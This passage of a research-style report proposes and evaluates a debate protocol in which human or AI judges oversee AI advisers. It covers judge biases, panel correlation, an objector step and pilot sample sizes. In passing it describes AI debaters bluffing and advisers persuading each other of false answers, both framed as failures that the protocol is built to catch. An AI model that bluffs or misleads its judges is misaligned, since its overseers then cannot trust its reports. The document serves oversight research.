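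Judges should see all the evidence that the debaters see, wherever secrecy and length permit, because debate looks more effective than it is if the arguments are the judge's only source of information. This rule is well supported for experiments. It is less clear that a busy person does better with a 300-page file than with ten good quotations, so software should check the quotations and link each one to its source.

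Each judge should record an answer and a probability before reading any arguments. Carro and colleagues did this, and it is a good way to measure the effect of a debate, but the evidence here doesn't show that it makes judges more accurate. People may even cling to an answer because they have written it down. The debaters should not see these first answers.

Before giving a verdict, the judge should also write a short reply to the strongest objection to their preferred answer and say what they checked. AI judges that checked the arguments themselves benefited more from debate, and Israeli officers could ignore the 2023 warnings because nobody had to answer them. Neither finding shows that requiring a reply makes people check. An organiser can test this by planting a false quotation in a few practice debates and counting how many judges notice.

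### How many rounds and judges

One critique is enough to start with, because further rebuttals hardly changed judges' verdicts in the experiments with untrained debaters. This evidence is fairly strong for code and logic problems. An assigned objector is more likely to bluff, so the adviser should be allowed to reply once.

Each critique and reply should be no longer than about 150 words, a limit that worked for Kenton and colleagues, even though a subtle error may take longer to explain. Length affects AI judges even when the debaters are untrained. Yang and colleagues added meaningless padding to answers and measured a bias of about 13 per cent in the MiniMax judges and 55 per cent in the smallest Qwen judge.

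The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the two answers. An AI judge should therefore read every debate in both orders, and a verdict that changes should count as "not enough evidence". Human judges would remember the first reading, so the organiser should show one order to half of them and the reverse order to the rest.

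A panel of three people who vote without discussing the case is a sensible choice. The evidence for it is moderate, because the successful three-person groups in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were hypothetical. Requiring AI judges to agree is a bad idea. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for judges in the majority.

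Adding AI judges is much less useful than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Three would have been worth about 1.7. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, although nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

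### What would show that these choices are wrong

| Choice | Result that would count against it | Sign of failure in use |
|---|---|---|
| Debate only after an audit | Debate helps just as much when the critic is no better than the judge | The judge follows the critic even when the critic is wrong |
| Chosen sides, with an objector after agreement | A second look without an objector catches as many errors | The judge rejects right and wrong agreed answers equally often |
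| "Neither" and "not enough evidence" | Judges choose "neither" no more often when both answers are wrong | Judges never use these verdicts, or use them for every hard question |
| Debaters of equal skill | Accuracy stays the same whichever model defends the truth | One model wins far more than half its debates across both sides |
| All the evidence for the judge | Judges do better with selected quotations | Judges cite only what the debaters quoted |
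| A recorded first view | Judges who record nothing beforehand finish more accurate | Judges almost never change their answers |
| A reply to the strongest objection | Writing a reply makes no difference to accuracy | Replies merely repeat one side's words |
| One critique of up to 150 words | Longer exchanges expose errors that short ones miss | The critic wins almost every time, or cannot finish an explanation |
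| Three judges who vote separately | One judge does as well | All three keep making the same mistakes |

### A protocol to test

The following procedure combines these choices. It is a proposal, and no experiment has yet tested the whole of it.

1. Three judges receive the question and the evidence. Each privately records an answer and the probability that it is right.
2. Two AI advisers from different companies answer the question separately. Neither knows the other's answer or anything about the judges. Each gives its reasons in up to 150 words and names the evidence that would change its mind.
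3. If the answers differ, each adviser writes one critique of the other's answer, again in up to 150 words. They write at the same time, so neither has the last word. Each then keeps its answer or changes it, and gives a reason. The judges see both the original answers and any changes.
4. If the advisers agree, either from the start or after step 3, a third model receives instructions to object. It must point to the particular step or passage most likely to be wrong. If it finds no serious error, it must say so and name the part most worth checking. One adviser replies.
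5. Software enforces the word limits, checks every quotation against the evidence and repeats any calculation that it can.
6. Each judge writes a reply to the strongest objection to their favoured answer, then chooses one of the proposed answers, "neither" or "not enough evidence". They give a new probability and do not consult one another.
7. An answer with at least two votes stands. The question goes to a human expert if no answer gets two votes, or if two judges choose "neither" or "not enough evidence".
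8. The organiser keeps every answer, argument and vote, and scores them when the truth becomes known.

Suppose the question is whether a supplier may raise its price in March, and both advisers say yes. The objector points to a clause that requires 60 days' notice. The judges can read the clause and look for the date on the supplier's letter, so they don't need to know whether the objector believes its own case. They should know that the objector was instructed to object, so they don't mistake its disagreement for a warning.

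Step 4 is there partly because advisers who change their minds can convince each other of something false, and a judge may then accept it without question. The objector gives the judge a reason to check their conclusion.

The records in step 8 need to include the raw text of each verdict. In Yang and colleagues' debate experiment, some pairs of judges appeared to improve by up to 32 percentage points. But the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and the researchers had not kept the original responses, so nobody can now tell how much of the improvement came from debate.

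### How large the pilot must be

Suppose one procedure produces 60 per cent right answers and another 65 per cent. The pilot should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, while running only a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The number of judgments needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.05².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. The middle bracket measures the chance variation in right and wrong answers, and 0.05 is the difference between the procedures. The result is about 1,470 independent judgments per condition. The free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does this calculation for other figures.

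| Accuracy of the two procedures | Judgments needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% and 62% | about 9,300 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% and 70% | about 360 |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 92 people judged single debates. A comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 people in total, spread over ten combinations of procedure and prior belief, to detect a medium-sized effect. That is reasonable for a first experiment, but far too few to choose between two procedures that both work fairly well.

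For judgments to be independent, each should ideally come from a different person and concern a different question. Fifteen people judging each of 98 questions also make 1,470 judgments, but one unusual question then affects 15 of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the standard error for one reading test was three times as large once the calculation allowed for questions that shared a passage. With clustering that severe, 1,470 judgments would provide about as much information as 160 independent ones.

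Using AI judges can reduce the number of questions needed, because a fresh copy of the model can judge the same question under each procedure without remembering the last attempt. The researcher then uses McNemar's test to compare the procedures on only the questions where one succeeded and the other failed. Detecting the same 5-point gap takes about 630 questions if the procedures differ in this way on 20 per cent of them, and about 940 if they differ on 30 per cent. A pilot with one AI judge cannot show how people, or another model, would respond.

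### What to compare

| Condition | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, with the same evidence and time | Whether the arguments help at all |
| One adviser that chose its answer | Whether a judge needs an opponent |
| Two advisers who argue separately | Whether replying to each other adds anything |
| One answer and one critique from a critic free to agree | Whether a cheaper procedure is enough |
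| Debate with one true and one false assigned answer | How the results compare with earlier debate experiments |
| The full protocol | Whether the proposal works |
| The full protocol with a second look instead of an objector | Whether the objection matters, or only the extra attention |

Testing all seven conditions with people would take 10,290 judgments. Running all seven with AI judges first, then testing only the judge alone, the single critique and the full protocol with people, would still take 4,410 human judgments. The questions should have answers that became known after the models' training ended, because any procedure looks unnecessary if a model learned the answer in training.

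The organiser should choose the main comparison in advance. The best candidate is the full protocol against a single critique, because the critique needs the fewest resources of the procedures with good evidence behind them. Testing several comparisons makes a false positive more likely, and the usual Holm correction compensates by requiring stronger evidence. If three comparisons each had to pass its strictest threshold, the pilot would need about 1,960 judgments per condition.

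Judges who choose "not enough evidence" should still give a best guess, so that the accuracy comparison covers every question. The organiser should separately report how often judges chose that verdict, how many wrong answers they approved and how many right answers they rejected. The organiser can also use the judges' probabilities to compare calibration.

The last two conditions test the objector, but only on questions where the advisers agree. If they agree 70 per cent of the time, each condition will have about 1,030 such questions, more than the 690 or so needed to distinguish 90 per cent accuracy from 85 per cent.

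The test with sides swapped belongs in the condition with assigned answers. For each question, model X defends the true answer in one debate and model Y defends it in another. The organiser presents each debate in both orders, which makes four versions, and shows each human judge only one. Carro, Mester and colleagues used the same arrangement for their simultaneous debates in 2025. With four models, and so six pairings, they collected 24 verdicts on each question.

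Suppose judges are right 80 per cent of the time when model X defends the truth and 56 per cent when model Y does. Their overall accuracy is 68 per cent, but that average hides how heavily the verdict depends on who is arguing: X wins 80 per cent of its debates when it is right and 44 per cent when it is wrong, or 62 per cent altogether. The organiser should match the models more closely before trusting the protocol. If the gap appears only when a model argues against the answer it would have chosen, the cause may be belief rather than skill, and two copies of the same model would show the same pattern.

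Before the pilot begins, the organiser should also write down which results would end the project. If the full protocol does no better than a single critique, the organisation should use the single critique instead. If the objector makes judges reject right answers as often as wrong ones, the organisation should drop the objector and spend the money on having an expert check a random sample of agreed answers.
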